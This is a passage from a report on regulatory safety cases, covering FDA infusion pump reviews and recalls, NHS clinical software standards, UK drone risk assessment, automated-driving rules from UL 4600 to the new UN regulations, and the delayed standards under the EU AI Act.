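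Several recommendations come from FDA's experience of reviewing earlier cases. Companies should write a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that their search for hazards was complete. They should justify their criteria for judging each safety measure good enough, and trace every hazardous situation to at least one measure tested in the final design. FDA also compares the arguments with reports from pumps already in use. For example, if a company argues that a certain battery failure is very unlikely, a reviewer can look for that failure in reports on the company's previous pump model.

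These tables, drawn from failures across the whole industry, help a reviewer check whether a manufacturer has left a hazard out of its case. This partly addresses a worry raised by practitioners whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed. The tables don't help with hazards nobody has reported yet, and FDA tells companies to look for hazards beyond those listed.

### How the first cases went and what they cost

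Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reports that an FDA branch chief judged the early assurance cases for infusion pumps inadequate. Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed pumps, also said that having to prepare them was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

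FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* contains the most direct evidence on how safety cases affected the agency's review. FDA treated 30 submissions from April 2010 to August 2012 as a pilot. It found that companies took longer to answer its questions but withdrew fewer submissions. It also cleared more pumps, which is a benefit only if those pumps were safe. Its own review time did not change significantly. FDA gives no figures for these results and does not say which earlier submissions it used for comparison. It had also begun asking for more testing and encouraging companies to meet its staff early, and either change could have reduced withdrawals.

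FDA and the industry disagreed about how much work was involved. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a filing on the paperwork burden, records three estimates. The costs below use FDA's figure of $65 an hour, which it based on the wages of marketing managers and lawyers. The last row assumes 160 working hours in a month.

| Source of estimate | Time per safety case | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
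| FDA | 112 hours | $7,280 |
| A commenter, for an experienced team | 560 hours (10 for each of 56 hazards) | $36,400 |
| Another commenter's informal survey of pump makers | 12.83 months on average, 36 at most | $133,000 on average |

Much of the difference arises because the estimates count different work. FDA left out finding hazards and testing safeguards against them, because other rules already required this work. If companies were doing it properly, the safety case added only the cost of writing the argument. But FDA had asked for safety cases because it thought many companies were not designing and testing their pumps well enough. For those companies, the real cost was probably closer to the higher estimates. FDA did not plan to add reviewers.

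### From FDA guidance to an industry document

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology, published guidance on how to write these cases in *Medical device safety assurance case report guidance* (2014), known as TIR38. AAMI (2019) describes the second edition as help in meeting FDA's requirements for pumps. It includes a detailed hypothetical example and connects the safety case to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

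FDA added TIR38 to its list of recognised standards in July 2019. Mulero (2019) reports in *FDA Recognizes Standards for Medical Device Interoperability, Safety Assurance Cases* that it was the first document on safety cases to be recognised. In support of safety cases, AAMI argued that reviewers often face thousands of pages of design documents with no summary of why the designers think the product is safe.

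The pump cases led to a standard, but it covers how to write the argument, not how reliable a pump must be. The two federal assessors whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed said that manufacturers had started to submit cases made with commercial software, which usually made the cases easier to review.

### Did pump recalls fall?

FDA's stated aim was to reduce recalls and adverse events. In *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) examined 70 Class I recalls from 2001 to 2017. Recalls peaked in 2013, which had a fifth of the total, and then gradually declined. FDA attributed 28 of the recalls to device design, far more than to any other cause.

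The decline began before the final guidance came out in December 2014, so the timing gives little support to the idea that safety cases caused it. The earlier rise may partly reflect closer scrutiny of pumps that were already in hospitals, because FDA started inspecting all 20 registered pump manufacturers in November 2011 and closer inspection finds more faults.

More recent data show no lasting fall in recalls. FDA's *TPLC* database lists 90 recalls of general infusion pumps from 2021 to March 2026, of which 46 were Class I. From 2005 through 2009 there were 87, of which 14 were Class I. The later list excludes insulin pumps and several other types that have their own product codes, so a complete count would be higher. But it includes recalls by repair companies, whose mistakes a manufacturer's safety case may not prevent. Changes in how FDA grades recalls, or in how many pumps hospitals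 use, could also explain some of the difference.

Adverse event reports are even harder to interpret. The same database has about 1.38 million for the later period, but 888,000 date from 2022. Over the whole period, about 712,000 reports mention a crack in the device, and about 695,000 record no symptoms in the patient. A company that reports every cracked device in bulk can raise the total more than a dangerous software fault would.

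Baxter wrote a safety case for its Novum IQ hospital pump, following the 2014 guidance, to show that it had dealt appropriately with hazardous situations arising from the pump's design, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The FDA cleared the pump in March 2024 (FDA, 2024), 1,079 days after receiving the submission, according to 510k Database's *K211122 Novum IQ Large Volume Pump*. In August 2025 Baxter warned hospitals that software faults could leave the pump's main screen blank during an infusion. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Baxter Novum* (2025) lists 43,922 units and attributes the fault to software design. Hospitals could keep using the pumps with precautions, but Baxter told them to consider another pump for high-risk drugs or critically ill patients.

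This shows that a pump can pass review with a safety case and still have a serious software fault. Writing the safety case may still have helped Baxter find and fix other faults, and there would be no record of any recalls this prevented. To estimate the effect of safety cases, researchers would have to compare many pumps that had them with similar pumps that did not, allowing for the pumps' age and the number in use.

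### Health software in England

A hospital's electronic records can harm a patient if they show the wrong allergy or hide a test result, but much software of this kind is not legally a medical device. NHS England, which runs the health service, covers it with two mandatory standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals, general practices and other organisations that use the software. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that both groups must assess the risks.

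The manufacturer and the organisation using the software each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. The manufacturer records in a hazard log how the software could harm patients, decides how to control each hazard, and writes a clinical safety case report to justify accepting the remaining risk. The organisation then does the same for its own setting. It can start from the manufacturer's report, but the manufacturer cannot know how many staff a ward has, which other systems the software will exchange data with, or what people will do when it stops working.

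Software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note shows why both assessments are needed. NHS England's April 2025 guidance applies both standards to these tools. Suppose a patient says "I'm not allergic to penicillin, but my son is", and the draft lists a penicillin allergy. The manufacturer can measure how often the software makes such mistakes with different accents and levels of background noise, and can stop it from filing a note until the doctor approves it. Whether that approval protects patients depends on the clinic. A doctor with a patient every ten minutes may approve the draft without reading it properly, so the clinic has to check a sample of approved notes, allow enough time for reading, or accept that the control is weaker than the manufacturer assumed.

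The supplier may also replace the underlying language model. The note may then contain different kinds of mistakes, even though the screen looks the same and the doctor does nothing differently. The manufacturer has to reconsider its safety case, and the clinic can reconsider its own only if the manufacturer tells it about the change.

The manufacturer's and the user's own safety officers sign these documents, and in most cases no outside regulator approves them. Some software that the NHS buys centrally is an exception. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the supplier of this software submits its risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log, and NHS England's clinical safety group must sign them off before it authorises release.

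Compliance appears to be patchy among the organisations that use the software. In January 2025 a council of clinical safety officers warned that healthcare organisations' past failure to follow the standards could put patients at risk, according to a news summary on Mediformatica's *DCB0160 standard* page. The officers see the problem at first hand, but their warning does not show how many patients have come to harm. In 2016 Sujan and colleagues found little established evidence about whether safety cases improve safety management in healthcare.

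### The review of the NHS standards

NHS England began a review of both standards in December 2024, partly because of the clinical risks of AI and increasingly complex cyber threats, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* describes another reason, which was a shift by software companies away from "waterfall" development, in which a team completes each stage before starting the next. A safety case written once before release suits waterfall development much better than it suits a product that changes every two weeks, because with frequent updates someone has to decide each time whether the change is large enough to reopen the argument.

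The review team held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, healthcare providers and safety officers between January and July 2025, according to SCSC, a British association of safety engineers. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says the responses will shape the revised standards and the practical support for them. The current versions of the two standards date from 2018 and still applied when the consultation closed, nearly two years after the review began. During those two years, clinics were adopting automatic note-taking tools that did not exist when the standards were written.

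The old rules still imposed duties on those clinics. The standards require an argument about the risks of a particular product, so they apply to a language model as readily as to a booking system. But they do not specify how many invented sentences per thousand notes would be acceptable.

### Drones in Britain: the operating safety case

Traditional aviation law is written for aircraft with a pilot on board and a design certified by the authorities. Applying the same requirements to a small camera drone would cost far more than the risk justifies. British rules therefore divide drone flights into three categories. The "open" category covers low-risk flights that need no individual permission, and the "certified" category covers flights about as risky as those of crewed aircraft. Flights between these two fall into the "specific" category, where the operator needs an authorisation from the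 CAA.

For some common types of flight, the CAA has done the risk assessment and published the conditions. Operators planning other flights had to write an operating safety case that described their organisation and procedures, gave technical details of the drone, and assessed the risks of the flights. A company that wanted to inspect power lines beyond the pilot's sight, for example, had to explain what would happen if the radio link failed and how the drone would avoid a low-flying helicopter.

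This allowed operators to fly before detailed rules for their work existed. But each operator made its own argument, so two companies planning much the same flight could identify different hazards and rate them differently. The CAA's assessors had to follow each argument from the beginning, and applicants could not easily predict what would satisfy them.

On 23 April 2025 the CAA introduced UK SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), which replaced the operating safety case for new applications. The CAA wanted more consistent decisions, clearer expectations, and a system that could handle more applications for more complex flights. The method adapts version 2.5 of an assessment developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, so British operators now use much the same approach as those in other countries.

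### How UK SORA works

The assessment has ten steps:

1. Describe the planned operation.
2. Find the initial ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
3. Lower that score if measures on the ground justify it.
4. Find the initial risk of meeting another aircraft.
5. Lower it if, for example, the operator will fly only at times or places with less traffic.
6. Work out how well the drone or its pilot must be able to detect and avoid the remaining traffic.
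7. Combine the ground and air risks into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL.
8. Decide how reliably the drone must stay out of neighbouring areas.
9. Look up the safety objectives for that level and how strong the evidence for each must be.
10. Put the evidence together and submit it.

Suppose a company wants to survey farmland with a drone that has a 2.5-metre wingspan and flies at 25 metres per second, over an area with about 300 people per square kilometre. In the international version's table, the initial ground risk is 5. If the company can show that most of those people will be indoors, where a roof protects them, the score falls to 4. With an air risk of "b", the second lowest of four classes, the result is SAIL III. Without the reduction it would be SAIL IV, which requires stronger evidence. With an air risk of "c", the result would be SAIL IV with or without the reduction.

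The international method aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. Each step up in ground risk means that a crash would kill roughly ten times as many people on average, so the operator must lose control of the drone a tenth as often. At a ground risk of 5, for example, a crash would kill roughly 0.01 people on average. SAIL IV corresponds to losing control no more than once in 10,000 flight hours, which gives

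0.01 deaths per crash × 1/10,000 crashes per hour = 1 death per million hours.

SAIL levels thus resemble the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 and share the same difficulty. A small company with one drone can't fly enough hours to demonstrate such a rate, so much of its evidence concerns design, maintenance, training and procedures. For the least demanding objectives, the operator only has to declare that it complies. The next level requires supporting evidence, and the highest requires an independent body to check it.

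### Who did the work and who set the limit

In each case the applicant wrote the argument, and the regulator or health service later supplied more of its structure. The cases differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable.

| Product | Who writes the case | Structure supplied by the authorities or industry | Who sets the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion pumps | The manufacturer | Four system hazards, tables of possible causes, TIR38 | The law, by comparison with a pump already on sale |
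| Health software | The manufacturer and the organisation using it | Required documents and roles | Mostly the manufacturer and user, within their own risk criteria |
| Drones, until 2025 | The operator | Guidance on the contents of the case | The operator proposed, and the CAA decided each case |
| Drones, under UK SORA | The operator | Ten steps, risk scores and safety objectives | The method, through its target and tables |

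The drone case comes closest to the handover from safety cases to standards that Adler and Klaes proposed. But the standard came largely from an international group, not from the British safety cases alone, and operators must still show that their evidence meets each objective. The standard also moves some work to manufacturers, who can have a drone model assessed once by a CAA-approved organisation. Their customers can then use the result in their own applications instead of each gathering the same technical evidence.

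FDA had more information than the other two when it drew up its requirements, because it could use years of failure reports from hospital pumps. These reports helped it list hazards, but it kept comparison with older pumps as the test for clearance. NHS England has required safety cases for health software for well over a decade but has not yet set a common limit on how often such software may be wrong. A limit would be hard to choose, since the same error rate may be tolerable in an appointment letter and dangerous in a list of medicines.

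## Case reports from automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least in some conditions. In 2019, when no approval standard for driverless cars existed, the British government told companies to write a safety case before testing an ADS on public roads. Later, an American standard described what such a case should contain, and several developers published parts of theirs. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that require a manufacturer to have a safety case to get an ADS approved.

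### Road trials in Britain

British law already allowed companies to test automated vehicles on public roads. The vehicle had to be roadworthy and insured, and a driver or operator, in the vehicle or outside it, had to be ready to take control. Instead of requiring a permit, the government published a code of practice in 2015. In the 2019 version, it told organisations to write a detailed safety case before a trial and publish a shortened version. The code is not law, but after a crash a court could consider a company's failure to follow it.

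In 2020 the standards body BSI published PAS 1881, which specifies what these cases should cover. BSI produces a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard, usually because a sponsor needs one quickly. The government sponsored this one. PAS 1881 requires a company to describe the vehicle, the route and the conditions of the trial, assess the risks, and explain how it will train operators and deal with incidents and changes.

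A safety case for a trial is easier to make than one for a driverless service, because much of the argument can rest on the operator. If a shuttle bus travelling at 20 miles an hour suddenly steers towards the kerb and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice and take over, the bus covers about 13 metres first. The company can test its operators' reactions, shorten their shifts, lower the speed or avoid roads with narrow pavements. It doesn't have to show that the software hardly ever makes this mistake until it removes the operator, and PAS 1881 sets no limit on how often the software may fail.

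### UL 4600 and the missing pass mark

UL 4600 is a standard for products that work without human supervision. The American standards organisation UL published it in April 2020, and its main author was Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The developer must write a safety case, and the standard has long lists of topics to consider, such as unusual road users, dirty sensors, careless maintenance and passengers who misbehave. Some topics are mandatory, and developers may leave out others if they give a reason. The lists serve the same purpose as the FDA's tables of infusion pump hazards.

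UL 4600 sets no driving test or maximum crash rate, so the developer chooses its own acceptance criteria and justifies them. An assessor from outside the development team, who may work for the same company, then checks whether the safety case is complete and well reasoned. A vehicle can therefore conform to UL 4600 even if no one outside the company has agreed that it is safe enough.

A maximum crash rate would also be very hard to test before a vehicle goes into service. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do. Road deaths were then running at 1.09 per 100 million miles. With no deaths at all during the test, 95% confidence requires

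3.0 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

The 3.0 comes from the same calculation that gave 30,000 trials for the warehouse robot's detector. If the developer changes the software substantially partway through, it also has to argue that the earlier miles still count.

### What developers have published

Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, published the framework of its safety case in 2021 as a GSN tree. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Below it are five claims, which in simplified form are:

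- Proficient: the vehicle is safe when everything works.
- Fail-safe: the vehicle is safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company finds potential safety problems and corrects them.
- Resilient: the vehicle is safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the organisation that builds and runs the vehicle deserves trust.

Most of this structure came from Uber's self-driving unit, which published a similar framework in 2019 and which Aurora later bought. The fifth claim covers matters that a vehicle test would miss, such as whether employees can report a problem without being punished.

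To support its "fail-safe" claim for a tyre that bursts at motorway speed, Aurora would need evidence that the lorry detects the burst, stays in its lane and stops somewhere reasonable. To support its "continuously improving" claim, it would need a way to discover that one batch of tyres bursts more often than the rest. Outsiders can read the claims but not most of the supporting test results, so they can judge whether the framework covers burst tyres but not whether the lorry can handle one.

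In April 2025 Aurora declared its safety case complete for the route between Dallas and Houston and began commercial trips with nobody in the driver's seat. It did not need a regulator to approve the safety case. A few weeks later Paccar, which builds the lorries, asked for a person in that seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said that the observer would not drive and that safe operation did not depend on having one. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, reports that Aurora has since introduced a second generation of driverless lorries across 10 routes and plans to have about 200 by the end of 2026.

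Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its method for making a safety case in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The case's top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design (a sensor fails), its driving (it pulls out too close to a cyclist) or the running of the service (a passenger opens a door into traffic). It uses several acceptance criteria together, and its own managers decide whether to release the software.

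Using several acceptance criteria guards against a good average hiding a bad result. Suppose human drivers in a city kill eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance kills one occupant and four pedestrians. Total deaths have halved, from ten to five, but pedestrian deaths have doubled. For this reason, Koopman and Widen argue that lower overall risk is not enough. They would also require that a vehicle not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently, and that the developer conform to industry safety standards. Where the law sets no acceptance criteria, however, a developer is free to adopt weaker ones than Waymo's or Koopman's.

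### Two UN instruments and their dates

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. A working group had been drafting them since 2019. They cover vehicles ranging from cars that drive themselves on, say, a motorway but may ask a person to take over, to vehicles with no controls for a driver. The two sets have largely the same technical requirements, but Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal effect because they come under separate treaties.

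| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Countries | The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and others | Includes the United States, China and Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | Each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law |
| Who assesses the safety case | The authority that approves the vehicle type | An assessor chosen under national law |
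| Date | Expected on about 30 January 2027 | Established by the vote on 24 June 2026, with no effect on manufacturers until a country adopts it |

The formal notice of Regulation No. 185 that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments is dated 30 July. Under the 1958 treaty, governments then have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation is adopted and comes into force at the end of that period. A country can also accept it but delay applying it. The global technical regulation has no such waiting period. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that a successful vote establishes it at once. The date given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, roughly one month after the vote, is therefore wrong for both regulations.

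### From fixed tests to a safety case

An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 from 2020, contains a fixed pass mark of the kind that the new rules mostly avoid. It covers cars that can keep their own lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. If another vehicle cuts in, and its movement was visible for long enough beforehand, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

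closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. It allows the system 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes that it brakes at 6 m/s². A tester can stage the manoeuvre on a track and see whether the car passes. But covering a taxi in a city would take an enormous number of such formulas, because the taxi also meets double-parked vans, children, roadworks and police officers directing traffic.

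In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the working group told governments that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, had already supplemented tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

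A manufacturer must first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the automated driving system (ADS) is meant to drive, such as the area, road types, speed limits, weather and light. It then describes the system and explains how the design deals with hazards. On that basis, it sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. Each automated feature needs its own safety case, so a car that can drive itself on motorways and park itself would need two.

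The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft mixes the argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk with the argument that it complies with each of the regulation's requirements. The Alliance wants each argument made separately. A car may meet every requirement and still have a dangerous weakness that nobody anticipated. It may also break a rule safely, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a fallen tree.

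The manufacturer's safety management system must cover the whole life of the ADS, from development and production to use on the road, and must extend to suppliers. The draft called for periodic independent audits, both internal and external, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The authority also audits the system. Even if an audit establishes that a company investigates every near miss, its cars may still have many of them.

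Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, since each makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulation can run thousands of versions of a child running out from behind a van, varying the child's speed, the size of the van and the wetness of the road. A track test with a dummy can then repeat a few of those runs and show whether the real car brakes as the simulation predicted. Only real roads are likely to reveal something that nobody thought to simulate, such as a child in a costume that the cameras don't recognise.

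Simulation is useful only if it resembles reality, so manufacturers must demonstrate that their tools are credible. An amendment in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made them document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests, which are optional for each country under the global technical regulation.

After a vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor how the automated driving system performs and report critical events to the authority promptly and broader trends periodically. Vehicles must store data about the system's performance so that investigators can find out what happened. The authority can use the reports to check the safety case against the system's performance on the road.

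Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, points out that crash counts mean little unless the company also reports the distance driven. Ten crashes in 1 million miles is ten times the rate of ten crashes in 10 million. The carmakers object that the reporting thresholds would cover trivial events. A person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as needing medical attention, and a slight knock to a sensor can leave an automated car needing a tow.

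### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

Both instruments set a general requirement that the ADS be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". They also set more specific requirements, such as obeying traffic rules, responding to relevant objects and not causing collisions. According to Sidley, the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

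The phrase "competent and careful" doesn't specify which drivers to compare against or how much evidence is enough. In an invented example, a fleet of driverless taxis has 20 injury crashes in 10 million miles. Over the same distance in the same city, average drivers would have 30, and drivers who are sober, rested and paying attention would have 15. The fleet looks better than the average driver and worse than the careful one, but 20 crashes are too few to be sure of either. The fleet's true rate could plausibly be between about 12 and 31 crashes per 10 million miles, a range that includes both benchmarks.

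If the fleet drives 100 million miles and has 200 injury crashes, the plausible range narrows to about 17 to 23 per 10 million miles. The company can then be confident that its taxis have a lower injury crash rate than the average driver but a higher one than a careful driver. Whether they are safe enough depends entirely on which driver is the benchmark. The wording of the rules suggests the careful driver, but somebody still has to decide which crashes a careful driver would have avoided.

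### The draft guidance

A separate guidance document explains the requirements, without adding new ones, to help manufacturers and authorities interpret them in the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so Regulation No. 185 will probably come into force before the guidance is final.

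GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain how they define and apply the idea of a careful driver. It allows them to use different methods or combine several, and doesn't presume that any single method is better. Reviewers can question the explanation, but one manufacturer can still choose an easier comparison than another.

The guidance is more useful on how to judge evidence. The proposals collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include these:

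- Manufacturers can assess how completely they have tested a system by looking at the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. None of these is enough alone.
- Tests with users should include the range of people likely to use the vehicle, and not only engineers.
- Manufacturers should explain how they chose the number of participants, preferably with calculations.
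- If the ADS helped to cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer has to show how it dealt with the causes before approval.
- A performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how serious it is.

The last two soften the requirement that an ADS "shall not cause" collisions. Read literally, that requirement could permanently rule out a system after a single crash in testing. Under the guidance, the manufacturer has to find and correct the cause.

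Definitions can affect what a safety case covers. Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", but some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The drafters left the definition unchanged for now, noting that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

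### The United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's safety standards, which by law must be objective. The agency doesn't approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate and order a recall later. No federal standard covers how well an ADS drives, so a company can add an ADS to a car that meets the existing standards and use it without federal permission, though it may need a state's permission.

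A vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals usually needs an exemption from some of those standards. One legal ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as compliant vehicles. The applicant has to argue this from evidence, so the application resembles a small safety case in which the law sets the comparison. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes attaching separate operating terms to each exemption, which the agency can change as the technology develops or safety problems arise. A company might begin at low speed in one district and later get permission to cover a whole city. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 driverless taxis a year for two years, according to Fischer.

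In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which an independent assessor would review a developer's safety case and safety management system. The agency said then that the data, methods and metrics needed for performance standards "do not yet exist". By July 2026 it was preparing a first national performance standard for automated vehicles, supported by a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards group. The Secretary of Transportation had also asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory. Neither step is a federal requirement for a safety case. California proposed in 2025 to require one from applicants for its own state permits.

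Some problems appeared before either kind of rule was ready. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that driverless vehicles had shown a "clear pattern" of interfering with police and other emergency workers. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency asked developers for solutions but set no performance standard. Such failures may never appear in crash statistics, because a taxi can delay an ambulance without hitting anyone.

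Fischer reports that a bill in Congress would address part of the problem by requiring operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their vehicles out of a closed area within two minutes of a notice. The UN drafters instead required an ADS to have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and similar officials. The manufacturer chooses and defends that strategy. The American time limits would be easier to enforce, but they cover only the hotline and the closures. They don't specify what a car should do when it comes across a burning building before anyone has sent a notice.

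### China and Britain

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January the Chinese delegate had told the UN drafting group that the national rules build on the global technical regulation and add more detailed provisions, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China thus took up the global rules quickly but left less to the manufacturer's argument.

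In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. It can be a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide safety information that is false or misleading. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

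The Act itself doesn't require a safety case, although the Law Commissions, whose proposals it largely follows, had recommended that applicants submit one. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA made a similar proposal for low-speed automated vehicles in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023). Under its proposal, the regulator would receive a report covering the vehicle and its use, the safety analysis, the tests and the safety management system, along with an argument that this evidence is sufficient. The detailed regulations under the Act will determine how much of this becomes compulsory.

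Criminal liability for false information addresses a common worry about safety cases, that the writer has an incentive to present the product favourably. It helps less against honest mistakes, because a company that overlooked a hazard has not lied.

### Reviewers, secrecy and vague requirements

Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both told NHTSA that the careful-driver benchmark needs measurable criteria. Consumer Reports wants enforceable standards so that a company cannot define success for itself. It also found in a 2024 survey that 68% of American adults thought safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones. The Alliance fears that if nobody defines how many test scenarios are sufficient, a regulator can always ask for more.

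The drafters argue that a number chosen too early may be wrong, and would be awkward to replace once many countries had adopted it. The Alliance accepts part of this, since it calls the measurement of human driving an active area of research and still supported adopting the global rules. For now it would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, a concept that is more familiar to American lawyers but no easier to measure.

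Who reviews the case matters more when the criteria are vague. The Alliance says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for. It uses this to argue against requiring approval before sale in the United States, and prefers document audits, with enforcement after problems appear. Consumer Reports argues instead that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation, so NHTSA should assess them itself or require an outside expert to do so. The Alliance has an obvious interest in lighter review, but its point about capacity also applies to authorities that have already agreed to assess safety cases.

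Under the 1958 Agreement, a weak authority could affect other countries. If an authority with two ADS specialists grants a manufacturer approval, the other countries applying the regulation have to recognise it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that receive another country's approval. Britain replied that it applied only to those granting one. This arrangement avoids repeating the same assessment dozens of times, but it leaves the receiving countries dependent on the first reviewer. Under the treaty, they can stop sales of vehicles that do not conform to their approval, and monitoring reports may expose a poor assessment, but both safeguards take effect only after the vehicles are on the road.

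Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. A full safety case would reveal a great deal about a system's design to competitors, and American carmakers also fear that lawyers will use their internal safety analyses against them in court. The Alliance asked for confidentiality agreements, limits on disclosure and redacted public versions where appropriate. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, wants independent review and public summaries that protect commercial secrets. Both groups seem to accept a published summary, and Britain's code for road trials had included a request for one in 2019. A summary would be more useful if companies included the measured rate of each kind of failure, because the five claims in Aurora's framework could be made about almost any driverless vehicle, good or bad.

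The UN working group has listed the safety case requirements among the provisions to improve. It expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group for this next phase will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026, about eight weeks before Regulation No. 185 is due to come into force.

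## Case reports from artificial intelligence

Safety cases have so far filled little of the gap in the rules for AI. European standards for high-risk AI are late, and the EU responded by postponing the rules. Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) since 2024, and a few developers have promised them. California and New York require less, mainly a published safety policy and reports of serious incidents. The EU's code of practice goes further and calls for a report from developers that is close to a safety case.

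### Late standards under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI used in transport networks or robot-assisted surgery. Several of these can harm people without injuring them, so the broader term "assurance case" fits them better than "safety case".

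The EU AI Act states its requirements in broad terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. European standards are supposed to supply the detail. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements that the standard covers.

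The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, so companies faced broad requirements with no standards to explain them.

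The EU therefore postponed the rules. Parliament approved the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in mid-June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council approved it later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Much of the rest of the Act went ahead, and the authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

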